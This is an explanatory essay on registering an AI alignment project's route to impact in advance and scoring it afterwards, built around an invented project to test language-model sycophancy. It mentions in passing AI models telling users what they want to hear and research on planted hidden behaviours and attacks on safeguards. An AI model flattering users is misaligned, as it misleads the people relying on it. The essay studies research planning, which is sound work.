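# Stating an alignment project's route to impact in advance and checking it afterwards

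## What it means to register a project's route to impact

AI alignment teams often justify a project by benefits that lie several steps beyond the paper or tool they produce. Registering a project's *route to impact* means writing down, before the research begins, the chain of events by which the team expects the project to reduce risk from AI. This dated document, the *registered statement*, is kept so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Once the project is over, the team or an outsider compares the statement with what happened. The practice combines two older ones, the registration of clinical trials and the "theory of change" that evaluators of social programmes draw up.

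### Why the value of alignment research is hard to observe

Alignment is the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable AI systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls alignment's mission preventive. Alignment researchers have to justify confidence that a system will not do something, no matter who tries to make it do so, whereas most AI researchers have to show that a system can do something. The worst failures, such as people losing control of advanced AI, are still in the future, and nobody can ethically cause one to test a safeguard. If the harm never happens, observers still cannot tell whether the research prevented it or it was never going to happen.

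Outside checks are scarce even for the earlier question of whether a result is right. Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and had a single coder, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is still only about 28%.

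The other difficulty is that one result can be useful in many ways. Neel Nanda (2022), in *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability*, collected 19 arguments for how interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, might lower the risk of catastrophe. Some involve a *direct route*, in which someone uses the project's own output to make AI systems safer. For example, a developer might use interpretability tools to check a finished model for signs of deception before releasing it. Others involve an *indirect route*, in which the project helps through something else, such as training researchers, informing policy or enabling other research. A small discussion group quickly scored the 19 arguments out of ten and gave the highest score to an indirect one, that interpretability would speed up the rest of alignment research.

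A second look at a project can also reveal more routes to impact. Rohin Shah, commenting on Nanda's list, objected that auditing a finished model gains time only if people were unsure about the danger, the audit convinced most of them, and the extra time made a difference. A year later, Shah added a benefit the comment had missed, which is that rivals who know a developer audits its models deeply may feel less need to race it.

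### An invented project

In this invented example, a team plans to spend a year building a test for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear, in long conversations. The project's direct route to impact has three steps, and the team estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeed. The team builds a valid test (70%), a leading AI developer runs it before releasing a model (30%), and the developer changes the model's training because of the result (30%). Multiplying these estimates gives about a 6% chance that the whole direct route succeeds. The team also sees an indirect route, in which another research group uses the test in published work. It puts this at 50% if the test is valid, and so at 35% overall.

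A 6% chance may well justify a year's work if the harm is bad enough. It also means the team will very probably finish the year without achieving what it most hoped for.

### Benefits that turn up afterwards

Suppose that the test works but no developer uses it. In its final report, the team points out that two junior researchers gained research skills on the project and that a government adviser asked for a briefing. Both may be real benefits, but readers can't tell whether the team planned for them or looked for them only after developers didn't adopt the test. The report therefore doesn't show how well the team judges what its research will lead to, which a funder would want to know when considering its next proposal.

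Finding some benefit from a project afterwards is easier than it looks. If a project has 19 conceivable uses, each with an independent 5% chance of coming about, there is a 62% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup> ≈ 0.62), but only a 5% chance that any single use the team named in advance will. The same problem arises in data analysis. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes study registration, gives the example of a researcher who runs 100 tests, gets five "significant" results that may all be due to chance, and discusses only those five.

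None of this requires dishonesty. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) attributes much of it to hindsight bias, which makes an outcome look more predictable once it has happened. Researchers may misremember a study's purpose as closer to what they found. Vague predictions make this easier. For example, a biomedical researcher might predict that a treatment will improve health, see one of five health measures improve, and decide that this was the measure that counted. "Our project will reduce risk from AI" is similarly vague and leaves far more than five outcomes to choose from.

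Intentions are also hard to recover later, even for someone with no stake in the answer. The essay *What just happened?* tries to work out who had really been pursuing the alignment field's stated plan of advancing alignment faster than AI capabilities. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, the evidence includes a 2015 remark about the question guiding its research and a 2018 post warning readers not to draw direct links from that research to applications. The essay draws from this limited evidence a "sense" that the plan began as a background consideration. A dated statement of what the institute expected its work to lead to would have been better evidence.

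### How study registration began

In medicine, which faced a version of this problem first, unfavourable trials tended to disappear from the literature, and investigators who had measured several outcomes could report whichever looked best. By 2004, according to the editorial *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*, people had been demanding compulsory registration for almost 20 years. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* recounts that a 1997 US law required registration for trials under the Food and Drug Administration, and that a general public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, followed in 2000.

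Journals gave trial registration its decisive push. In September 2004 an international committee of medical editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) set out the details of the rule, which applied to trials that began recruiting from 1 July 2005. ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 one month after it took effect, according to *Evidence of selective reporting bias in hematology journals*.

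Psychologists later adopted the idea under the name *preregistration* and extended it to ordinary experiments. *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) specifies that the document must be timestamped, preserved so that nobody can change it without leaving a record, and eventually open to scrutiny, so private planning does not qualify. *Registration* in general means making a dated record of a plan or claim before anyone knows the outcome, in a form that is hard to change unnoticed. The evidence that registration improves research was still mostly correlational when Nosek and colleagues reviewed it. They cite a steep fall in the rate of positive results among a sample of clinical trials once investigators had to register their primary outcomes, but concede that experiments had not yet shown preregistered findings to be more reproducible.

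Study registration depends on distinguishing confirmatory from exploratory work. In *confirmatory work*, a researcher tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, and the main worry is a false positive. *Exploratory work* is a search for questions or hypotheses, with results and uses that nobody can yet specify, so the researcher worries more about missing something new. A researcher cannot use the same data both to form a hypothesis and to test it. Nosek and colleagues insist that preregistration favors neither kind of work and serves only to make clear which is which. It is disputed whether preregistration stays neutral once funders start reading the registered statements.

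The same distinction applies to routes to impact. If the sycophancy team discovers afterwards that its test is good for training newcomers, the discovery counts as an exploratory finding. It is a reasonable guess about how such projects have an impact, and the team can test it by including it in the statement for its next project.

### Method, predicted result and route

Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, criticized advocates of preregistration for confusing predictions with analysis plans. A registered analysis plan shows that the data did not influence the choice of statistical test, which controls the rate of false positives even when the researcher has no prediction. A registered prediction shows that the data did not influence the hypothesis, so the study can count as a test of the theory behind it. Ledgerwood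 observed that students who confuse the two come to believe that a result is more robust because they guessed it correctly.

In *Reply to Ledgerwood*, Nosek and colleagues argued that a prediction without an analysis plan is "inert", because it doesn't specify how the data will count for or against it. They granted that prediction has a value of its own, and compared it to a bank shot in basketball. Spectators are far more impressed if the player calls the shot before taking it, because otherwise they put it down to luck.

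For the sycophancy project, the method and analysis would cover which models the team tests, how long the conversations run and how the team scores the replies. The predicted result might be that models flatter users more as a conversation goes on. Whether a developer will ever run the test belongs instead to the route from result to lower risk, which a team can get entirely wrong even if its method and prediction are right.

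Ordinary registration does not cover a project's route to impact. De Angelis and colleagues list 20 items that investigators must supply, including the funding source, the intervention, the target sample size, and the primary outcome and when they will measure it. Investigators do not have to say who will use the finding or what will change as a result. This omission does little harm in medicine, because these journal editors were mainly concerned with trials meant to shape clinical practice, and the likely users of such trials are obvious. An alignment team usually has to make a case for who will use its findings.

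### Theory of change

The vocabulary for describing routes to impact comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators of anti-poverty initiatives should spell out a programme's assumptions in fine detail and then check which of them hold. A *theory of change*, in the sense that comes from this work, is a written account of the steps in a route to impact and the assumptions behind each.

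Weiss's worked example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people, and it breaks the idea that training leads to work into 15 small steps. Young people have to hear about the scheme, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to teach skills that somebody wants, there have to be decently paid jobs nearby, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay in those jobs. With so many steps that could fail, Weiss was not surprised that the best schemes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10%.

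Alignment researchers have adopted the term *theory of change*. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* attaches a short one to research agendas, and *Impact stories for model internals* is the published version of a 2023 workshop exercise in which interpretability researchers worked out exactly what they were aiming for and why. The exercise was meant to produce starting points for discussion. Weiss likewise wanted evaluators to follow new assumptions as they emerged during a programme, and did not ask anyone to freeze the original version. A registered statement therefore combines a theory of change, which comes from programme evaluation, with record-keeping rules from medicine. The team writes the theory of change, dates it, and records any later change as an *amendment* that leaves the earlier version readable.

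### Why a route is harder to register than a study

Investigators in a trial measure the outcome on a set date. For community programmes, Weiss could say only that outcomes would come after "a time lag of unknown duration", and the same is true of alignment projects. A developer might adopt the sycophancy test two years after the grant has run out, when nobody is checking any more.

Causes are also harder to separate. Weiss warned that neighbourhoods change for reasons unrelated to the programme. AI models also change for reasons unrelated to a given research project. A developer may train a model to flatter less because users complained or because a competitor did it first. In the invented route, the test result must cause the change, and the developer's staff may be the only people who know whether it did.

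A route also rests on far more assumptions than a laboratory prediction does. Even for ordinary studies, *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* (2025) questions how far registrations make room for the background assumptions behind a prediction. A failed prediction is hard to interpret if those assumptions aren't stated. If no developer runs the sycophancy test, the test may have been poor, or the team may have misjudged how developers choose their tests. Only a statement that spelled out both assumptions would help a reader tell which one was wrong.

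There is also no agreed measure of a project's value to safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals and estimated how often they agreed on which of two was better. They agreed 53% of the time before any discussion. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had talked in pairs and the analysis kept only judgements held with strong confidence, and to 77% on a final set of 92 pairs with clearly different scores. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but some was about whether a technique would work. A language model wrote the proposals and nobody carried them out, so the figures describe agreement about how promising projects looked, not about the impact they had. If experts differ this much over which project looks better, a registered statement cannot just name "value to safety" as its outcome and leave reviewers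 to judge it.

The practical answer is to register intermediate events, such as a developer running the test. According to Weiss, evaluators of programmes that help people stop smoking do something similar. They count how many people quit but do not measure the effect on health, because medical research has already established that quitting reduces illness and death. Nobody has established the corresponding link for the sycophancy project. Even if every step of the direct route happens and a developer changes its training because of the test, it will still be a matter of judgement whether a serious harm has become less likely.

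## Writing the route down before the work begins

A registered statement is only useful if a stranger can read it later and tell which parts came true. For the sycophancy project, the team has to write down who will run its test, what decision they should make differently as a result, and what harm this should prevent. It also has to write down what it assumes about AI, when each step should happen, and what it expects to happen without the project. The table gives a vague and a checkable version of each part, with invented details.

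| Part | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A better understanding of sycophancy | A public test that scores how far a model drifts towards the user's opinion over 50 turns, and that agrees with human raters on at least 80% of conversations |
| First user | AI developers | The pre-release testing staff at any of five developers that the statement names |
| Decision | Inform how developers train models | A developer changes a model's training before release and confirms, publicly or in writing, that the test result was a reason |
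| Effect on risk | Safer AI | The retrained model flatters less on the test, and the statement argues why less flattery makes a serious harm less likely |
| Assumptions about AI | Progress continues | Developers still release models that hold long conversations, still run outside tests, and have not already fixed the problem |
| Deadline | In the coming years | Test public by month 12, first run by a developer by month 24, change in training by month 30 |
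| Without the project | Nobody else is doing this | No comparable public test exists at the start, and the team sees a one-in-three chance that another group will release one in time |

The output is the only part the team controls, but its wording still matters because almost any team can finish a year with something it calls a test of sycophancy. The comparison with human raters lets a reader decide whether the test is valid, which is the step the team rated at 70%.

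Researchers can easily leave out the user and the decision, because academic papers rarely need them. *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, a set of slides from a 2022 workshop by the researcher Michael Aird, gives the example of someone who wants to study how sunlight changes a worm's behaviour because earlier studies looked only at other worms or at temperature. This identifies a gap in the literature but no decision that the study would improve. Aird recommends finding the relevant decision-makers before settling on a question and asking them what they are unsure about. The sycophancy team might learn that a developer's testing staff never run anything that takes longer than a day, and so avoid building a test that takes a week.

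It also helps to say who acts at each step. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Nailing the basics*, a 2023 guide from an organisation that trains charity founders, recommends writing "parents bring children to immunization camps" rather than saying only that the children arrive. A planner who has written "parents" will wonder why they might stay at home. Similarly, a planner who has written "the testing staff run it" will wonder whether their managers would let them delay a release over the result.

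The team can only support the effect on risk with an argument, such as that people will increasingly ask AI models to check dangerous plans and that a model trained to please will approve bad ones. Leaving out this argument can distort the project. Charity Entrepreneurship warns that a vaccination programme that aims only at the number of immunisations may choose a district with good clinics over one with more disease. Similarly, a team that aims only at a change in training may test whether the model compliments users' poems, which developers could easily train away, and neglect to test whether it agrees with a flawed safety plan.

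The guide describes four common mistakes. One is stopping short of the final benefit. Another is giving too little detail, either because the steps are far apart ("publish research", then "lives are saved") or because one step contains two events, such as a government both introducing and enforcing a regulation. The other two are having no plan to measure the steps and setting the document aside once it is finished. A team can keep revising a registered statement by adding dated amendments.

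### Multiplying the steps

The team's 6% for the direct route (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063) is right only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last 30% covers only changes that a developer makes because of the test result, since a developer is almost certain to change its training for some reason within 30 months.

A single step can contain several others. Before a developer runs the test, its staff must hear about it, get it working on their own systems and find time for it before a release. If the team gives the whole step a 30% probability, these three events need a probability of about 67% each. If the team estimates them separately and can't justify more than 50% for any of them, the step's probability falls to at most 12.5% and the whole route's to at most 2.6%.

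Splitting a route into more steps can also make it look less likely to succeed than it is. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%, but success at one step often makes success at the next more likely. If the testing staff asked for the test and helped to adapt it, the chance that they will find time to run it is well above 50%. The team should therefore estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

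The last row of the table gives a one-in-three chance that another group would have released a similar test with the same effect. In that case, the project makes little difference even if its whole route succeeds. Assuming this chance is unrelated to the project's own success, the probability that the project causes a change that would not have happened anyway is 0.063 × 2/3, or about 4%.

### Combining routes that share a step

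The indirect route has a 35% chance of success (0.7 × 0.5). Both routes start with a valid test, so both fail if the team doesn't build one. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore not 1 − (1 − 0.063)(1 − 0.35), or 39.1%, because that calculation assumes the routes are independent.

The correct method is to combine the routes only for the case in which the test is valid, and then to multiply by the chance of that case. This requires an assumption about how the later steps are related. The simplest is that, once a valid test exists, what developers do with it has no bearing on whether other researchers use it. The direct route then has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) and the indirect route a 50% chance, so:

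0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.09)(1 − 0.5)] = 0.7 × 0.545 ≈ 0.38

The mistake changes the estimate by only one percentage point here because the direct route adds little. The error grows as a team lists more routes. With ten indirect routes, each with a 50% chance given a valid test, treating the routes as independent gives 98.7%. The true figure cannot exceed 70%, however many indirect routes the team lists, because they all need a valid test.

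The simple assumption is probably also a bit generous. Developers may be more likely to run a test they have seen in other people's papers, in which case the two routes would tend to succeed together. If the direct route succeeded only when the indirect one did, the combined figure would be 35%.

Even a correct combined figure can mislead. "A 38% chance of impact" sounds much better than 6%, but nearly all of the 38% comes from the possibility that another group publishes something using the test. The statement should give each route its own probability and not lead with the total.

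### Indirect routes that can fail

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) object to demanding such a chain. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, they argue that requiring every project to reduce risk directly is simplistic. They draw on the study of accidents in complex systems, where analysts have moved away from looking for a single root cause. Accidents also depend on feedback loops and on background conditions such as an organisation's safety culture, the cost of safety features and pressure from competitors. Researchers who must link their work to a particular failure will overlook these conditions, though improving them may do more good.

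This is a good reason to accept indirect routes but a weaker reason to accept vague ones, since a remote cause usually has some nearer effects that people can look for. The prediction "The project will strengthen research on sycophancy" is too vague to fail. The team could instead predict that, by month 30, a group that shares no author with the project will publish results it obtained by running the test. That wording excludes the team's own follow-up work and papers that only cite the test.

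Other indirect benefits need the same treatment. Aird's slides suggest that a project's value will often come from improving the researcher's own later work, for instance by showing whether research suits them. If the sycophancy team expects to train two junior researchers, it could predict that both will lead an alignment project within a year of finishing. If it expects to inform policy, it could name the agency and the kind of document where the test should appear.

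A countable event can still be a poor sign of lower risk. For example, another group might use the sycophancy test only as a convenient benchmark in a paper about something else. The indirect route therefore needs a further step, such as the other group using the test to compare ways of reducing flattery. Adding that step would bring the probability below 35%.

### Whether the exercise is worth the time

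Two years before the workshop, Aird posted *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?* on a forum as MichaelA (2020), asking whether they do and whether they should. Aird knew of only two public examples from research organisations at the time, and later counted six. One came from Convergence Analysis, where Aird had worked until shortly before.

Aird thought more organisations should make these diagrams. A diagram might reveal that a line of research that fascinates the staff has no clear path to anything they want to achieve. It could also show which readers matter and whether to spend time meeting them, and it would give the organisation something to measure. Convergence wanted to improve the long-run future, which is practically impossible to assess directly, but with a diagram it could find measures for the steps along the way. Aird also warned that making a diagram takes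 time, may clarify nothing, and may lead people to neglect worthwhile projects that don't fit it. Another reason for doubt was that capable people ran these organisations and had mostly chosen not to make one.

Lukas Gloor, who had worked at a small research organisation in a young field, was the most sceptical of those who replied. Gloor thought that good researchers consider the path to impact in every decision, so writing it down produces a tedious and oversimplified account of what they already know, but expected the documents to become more useful as an organisation grows. Gloor also said that an earlier written exercise, which scored goals such as money and influence by their usefulness in different futures, had helped clarify objections to the organisation's strategy. Major changes followed about a year or two later.

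Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being, found the process painful but very useful. Plant thought that without it, each team member would have had a different plan in mind. The institute then surveyed the people it hoped to influence about what evidence would persuade them, and based its research agenda on their answers. Max Daniel agreed with the adage that plans are useless but planning is everything, and wanted plans to be public mainly to make leaders think harder. Daniel had seen managers try to evaluate a programme years after it began and find that nobody had recorded how participants were doing at the start.

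These are personal impressions, and nobody in the thread compared organisations that had drawn diagrams with similar ones that hadn't. They also concern whether a diagram improves the thinking of the people who draw it. Gloor's question about such documents, "Who is this for?", is easier to answer when a team registers one. The reader is then a funder or reviewer who did not take part in the planning and will want to know in two years what the team had in mind. Daniel conceded that publication can also push people towards plans that sound defensible over ones that are useful, a danger that is greater when money depends on the document.

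### The x-risk sheet

In an appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika provided an "x-risk sheet", a standard form for researchers to describe the route to impact of their own safety papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The sheet has 15 questions, seven answered in writing and eight by ticking a box.

The first eight questions are about long-term impact:

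- **Questions 1 to 4** call for written answers. Researchers sketch how the work should reduce existential risk, list the dangers it acts on directly, list the background factors it improves, and describe a future in which this line of research could prevent a sudden, large loss of life.
- **Questions 5 to 8** are boxes that mark possible weaknesses. Researchers tick them if the results are fragile, if no practical system is ever likely to do the task much better than people, if the approach relies heavily on human reliability, or if it costs so much in performance or money that competition would discourage its use.

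The next six are about side effects, because work on safety can also make AI more capable in general:

- **Questions 9 and 10** again need written answers. Researchers explain why the work helps safety more than it helps general capabilities, and then name a way in which it could bring danger closer.
- **Questions 11 to 14** are boxes for signs that the work advances capabilities. The signs are progress on standard capabilities tasks, help with general goals such as reasoning or planning, a skill that in people goes with general intelligence or education, and safety gains that come through gains in capability.

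Question 15 is a space for remaining doubts. The instructions warn that no single answer settles whether a paper matters for existential risk.

Of the items in the table's statement, the sheet covers the effect on risk and some of the assumptions. The box about outperforming people is partly meant to test what would happen without the work, since a future human-level AI might make some research redundant. But researchers do not have to name a first user or a decision, or give a probability or a deadline. The guidance invites but does not require them to say what would change their minds.

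Question 10 is a useful addition to any registered statement. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sample sheets. In the one for a method of finding hidden, maliciously planted behaviours in a model, they concede under this question that reliable detection could make armies more willing to trust AI. For a theoretical paper on power-seeking, they answered only "N/A". The sycophancy team would have an answer, because a company that wants users to keep chatting could use a good measure of flattery to produce more of it.

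At least six other papers included a completed sheet between June 2022 and March 2024, and Hendrycks is an author of four of those six. They range from the purely conceptual *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) to *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering concepts such as honesty inside a model. The most recent is *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which measures dangerous knowledge in language models and tests ways of removing it. Researchers may still be completing sheets in papers that are harder to find, but the practice doesn't seem to have become common across the field.

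### A story for any paper

The main objection to the sheet is that researchers can tell a story about how almost any AI paper reduces existential risk, whether or not it does. Those under pressure to show that their work is relevant will find such a story and fill in the sheet as a formality.

The completed sheets give this objection some support. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) is about training models to predict events. According to its sheet, better forecasts could improve political leaders' decisions, which would lower the risk of conflict and therefore of a faster move to AI weapons. According to the sheet in *The WMDP Benchmark*, removing dangerous knowledge from models should mean fewer cyberattacks, and so less economic and political turmoil, less risk of war between great powers and a lower chance of catastrophe. Each link is conceivable, but a paper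 on crop yields could also claim to reduce the risk of war, by way of food prices. Neither sheet gives a probability for any link, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against either story.

One argument for the sheet is that without it, researchers might make the same case to funders in conversation, where nobody else could challenge it. A fixed form also draws out real concessions that critics can quote. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for automated attacks on a model's safeguards, acknowledges in its sheet that such tools could make AI more reliable and so encourage companies to give it more autonomy. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) warns in its final answer that a model can be perfectly consistent and still unsafe.

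Writing the story down before the work begins would not make it less vague. If the forecasting paper's researchers had registered their answer on the first day of the project, it would be just as hard to refute. The story needs checkable wording, such as named users and deadlines, which could also go in a sheet attached to a finished paper. That sheet would still be a prediction about what happens after publication, because nobody knows on the day a paper appears who will use it.

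A team that writes its route down only at publication can fit it to the results. If the sycophancy test turned out to work only for short conversations, the team could write a persuasive sheet about short conversations, and no reader would learn that the project had aimed at something else. It would also be too late for the exercise to change the team's choice of project, which was the main benefit Aird hoped for.

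Attaching sheets to papers also leaves out projects that never produce a paper. The sycophancy team estimated that three in ten projects like theirs would fail to build a valid test. Many of those would end without a paper, so anyone who collected these sheets would overestimate how often such projects get past the first step.

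## Turning the route into predictions that can be scored

The sycophancy team's statement already names a user, a decision and a deadline. To check the statement against what happens, the team has to turn each step into a prediction with a probability, a date and a *resolution criterion*, which is a rule set in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true.

Forecasters have often left these out. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found many of them too vague to judge. For example, a forecaster in 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define how accurate a reliable forecast is. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 was specific enough to check. But even a precise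 forecast can be hard to score. To check a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people 15 and over. A good criterion should therefore also specify the evidence that will be used to settle the question.

The criterion for the second step of the team's direct route might read as follows. The prediction is true if, by the last day of month 24 (written as a calendar date), at least one of the five named developers has run the whole test on a model before releasing it. Either the developer's published report on the model or an email from its staff must confirm this. A trial run on a few conversations does not count. A named person outside the team decides unclear cases.

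The team's 30% for this step assumes a valid test, so the criterion also has to cover the case where the team never builds one. The team can either void the prediction in that case, or register the chance that both steps happen, 21% (0.7 × 0.3), and count a failure at either step as a miss. Voiding keeps the team's judgement of developers separate from its judgement of its own research, but it leaves fewer predictions to score, because an early failure voids every later prediction that depends on it.

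### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong, unless the probability was 0% or 100%. If a developer runs the test, 30% may still have been a sensible estimate, so judging a forecaster takes many predictions. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen.

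Someone can be well calibrated and still be no use. Suppose that half of a funder's grantees meet their first milestone. An employee who gives every grantee a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing between them. What this employee lacks is *resolution*, which in forecasting means giving high probabilities to events that go on to happen and low ones to events that don't. (The word has a different sense here from the one in "resolution criterion".)

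The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

Here n is the number of predictions, p<sub>i</sub> is the probability stated for event i, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't would score:

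(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

BS = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a chance p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and so best, when q equals p. Without the squaring, someone who believed the chance was 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for stating 70% and a better score of 0.30 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if honesty gives the best expected score, and Muehlhauser found that some forecasting studies had not used a proper rule.

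A low Brier score may also just mean that the questions were easy. If a team registers many routes at 6% each and 6% of them succeed, it will score about 0.056 (0.06 × 0.94) without showing that it can tell good routes from bad ones. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasters against a simple method applied to the same questions, such as a poll of broadly educated people.

It takes many predictions to check whether low probability estimates are accurate. With ten unrelated routes, the chance that none succeeds is 54% if each has a 6% chance and 82% if each has a 2% chance, so ten failures would be only weak evidence about which figure was right. Teams will learn more, and sooner, from predictions about the intermediate steps, where the probabilities are closer to 50%.

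### Open Philanthropy's record

Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety and other causes, has published an unusually detailed record of this kind. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how it worked. When staff recommended a grant, their internal write-up had an optional section for predictions, where they could state an outcome, the time by which they predicted it, and their confidence. They were asked to give a date rather than a phrase like "in one year", and advised to look through their write-up for expectations or worries they could turn into predictions. If the grant went ahead, the predictions went into a database. The employee who had investigated the grant later marked each one true, false or not assessed, typically when the grant came up for renewal.

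By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, modestly better than the 0.250 from always guessing 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave half the events a 70% chance and the other half a 30% chance would score 0.21.

Calibration was reasonably good overall, but resolution was weak, at 0.037, where the maximum is 0.25 if half of the events happen. Prieto reports that Muehlhauser thought people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of what they know, while better resolution requires research into each question. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. An alignment team about to spend a year on a project can spend longer than that on its predictions.

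Staff were overconfident when they felt almost certain. Events they gave a probability above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were only eight such predictions. Events they gave 10% or less, with an average of 6%, happened 12% of the time. An employee who recommends a grant has some reason to sound sure of it, and a team applying for a grant has more reason to do so.

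The scoring had weaknesses too. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, because they were the funder's main contact with the grantee. Prieto concedes that staff may have unknowingly picked events that were easy to predict, or interpreted ambiguous outcomes in their own favour. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because the grant might still be renewed, and there is no reason to think they were a random sample.

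Staff were about as accurate over long periods as over short ones, but this may be partly because they chose their own questions. Prieto suspects that they avoided distant events that seemed too hard to predict. About half of the predictions were for no more than two years ahead, and only 13% were for four years ahead or further.

Most of Prieto's published examples are also about milestones or the funder's future opinion. Staff predicted that one grantee would have employees in two more European countries, that another would hire analysts within three months, and that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. The example closest to a final effect is a prediction of more than 20 new pledges by companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, which would benefit the hens "if implemented". These records show that a funder can routinely collect and score predictions about its grants, but they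 provide little evidence about whether anyone can predict which research will lower the risk from AI.

### Forecasts of who will use the work

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* predicts whether anyone will use a project's work, which is one step further along the route than predicting what the project will produce. FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, applied the tool to 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking donations at the end of July 2026. The general question was whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on work the project produced after 1 August 2026. FutureSearch then decided what would count for each proposal. The tool ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and gave a probability for each of three donation levels. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

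Comparing levels of donation is harder than it looks. In a companion post, *using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a FutureSearch employee points out that donors pick projects they expect to succeed, so a donation is evidence of success even if the money changes nothing. The tool therefore had to estimate what the donation would cause, including how other donors would react. "No donation" in the table means only that this donor gives nothing, and the project may go ahead on other people's money. These are ten of the 18 proposals:

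| Proposal | What counts as success by the end of 2028 | Full request | No donation | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Timaeus (alignment research) | Two unaffiliated safety organisations or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 47% | 49% |
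| ControlAI (campaigning) | Its public statements list 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US, or from the European Parliament | $1 million | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build substantially on its new research | $400,000 | 38% | 45% | 55% |
| Apart Research | Two unaffiliated safety organisations or researchers build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 47% | 59% |
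| Understanding Trust (Abram Demski's research) | Two safety organisations or researchers adopt the work | $144,000 | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| Transluce (tools for overseeing AI) | Two leading developers or government safety institutes document using its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 25% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 20% | 26% |
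| GPAI Policy Lab | A recognised outside body uses, pilots or cites its work on verifying how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its public letter | $450,000 | 7% | 10% | 15% |

A high probability of success is not enough reason to donate, because a project may be likely to succeed without the donation. Timaeus has a good chance of success, but it has recently merged into a large new alignment nonprofit, so FutureSearch expects another donation to make hardly any difference. The cost of each added percentage point is not enough to choose between projects either, because their target outcomes differ. AI Safety Camp gains ten points for $50,000 and ControlAI gains 31 for $1 million, so a point costs about six times as much at ControlAI. But the camp's target is two adopted research outputs and ControlAI's is 250 parliamentary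 signatures, and these may differ in value by far more than a factor of six. FutureSearch warns against reading the table as a ranking of worth.

Nobody can score these forecasts until the end of 2028. FutureSearch, which has a product to sell, bases its confidence in them on its tool's record with thousands of other questions. It also gave three of the questions to Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, with the same criteria and background information. The two estimates were close for Transluce with no donation (21% from FutureSearch's tool and 25% from Claude). They were far apart for ControlAI (39% and 55%), because Claude accepted the organisation's own count of its supporters. They also differed widely for GPAI Policy Lab (11% and 28%), because Claude found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's tool missed, including that the lab's chief executive advises the EU on its AI law. Two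 forecasters given the same clear criterion are estimating the same thing, but their estimates can still be far apart.

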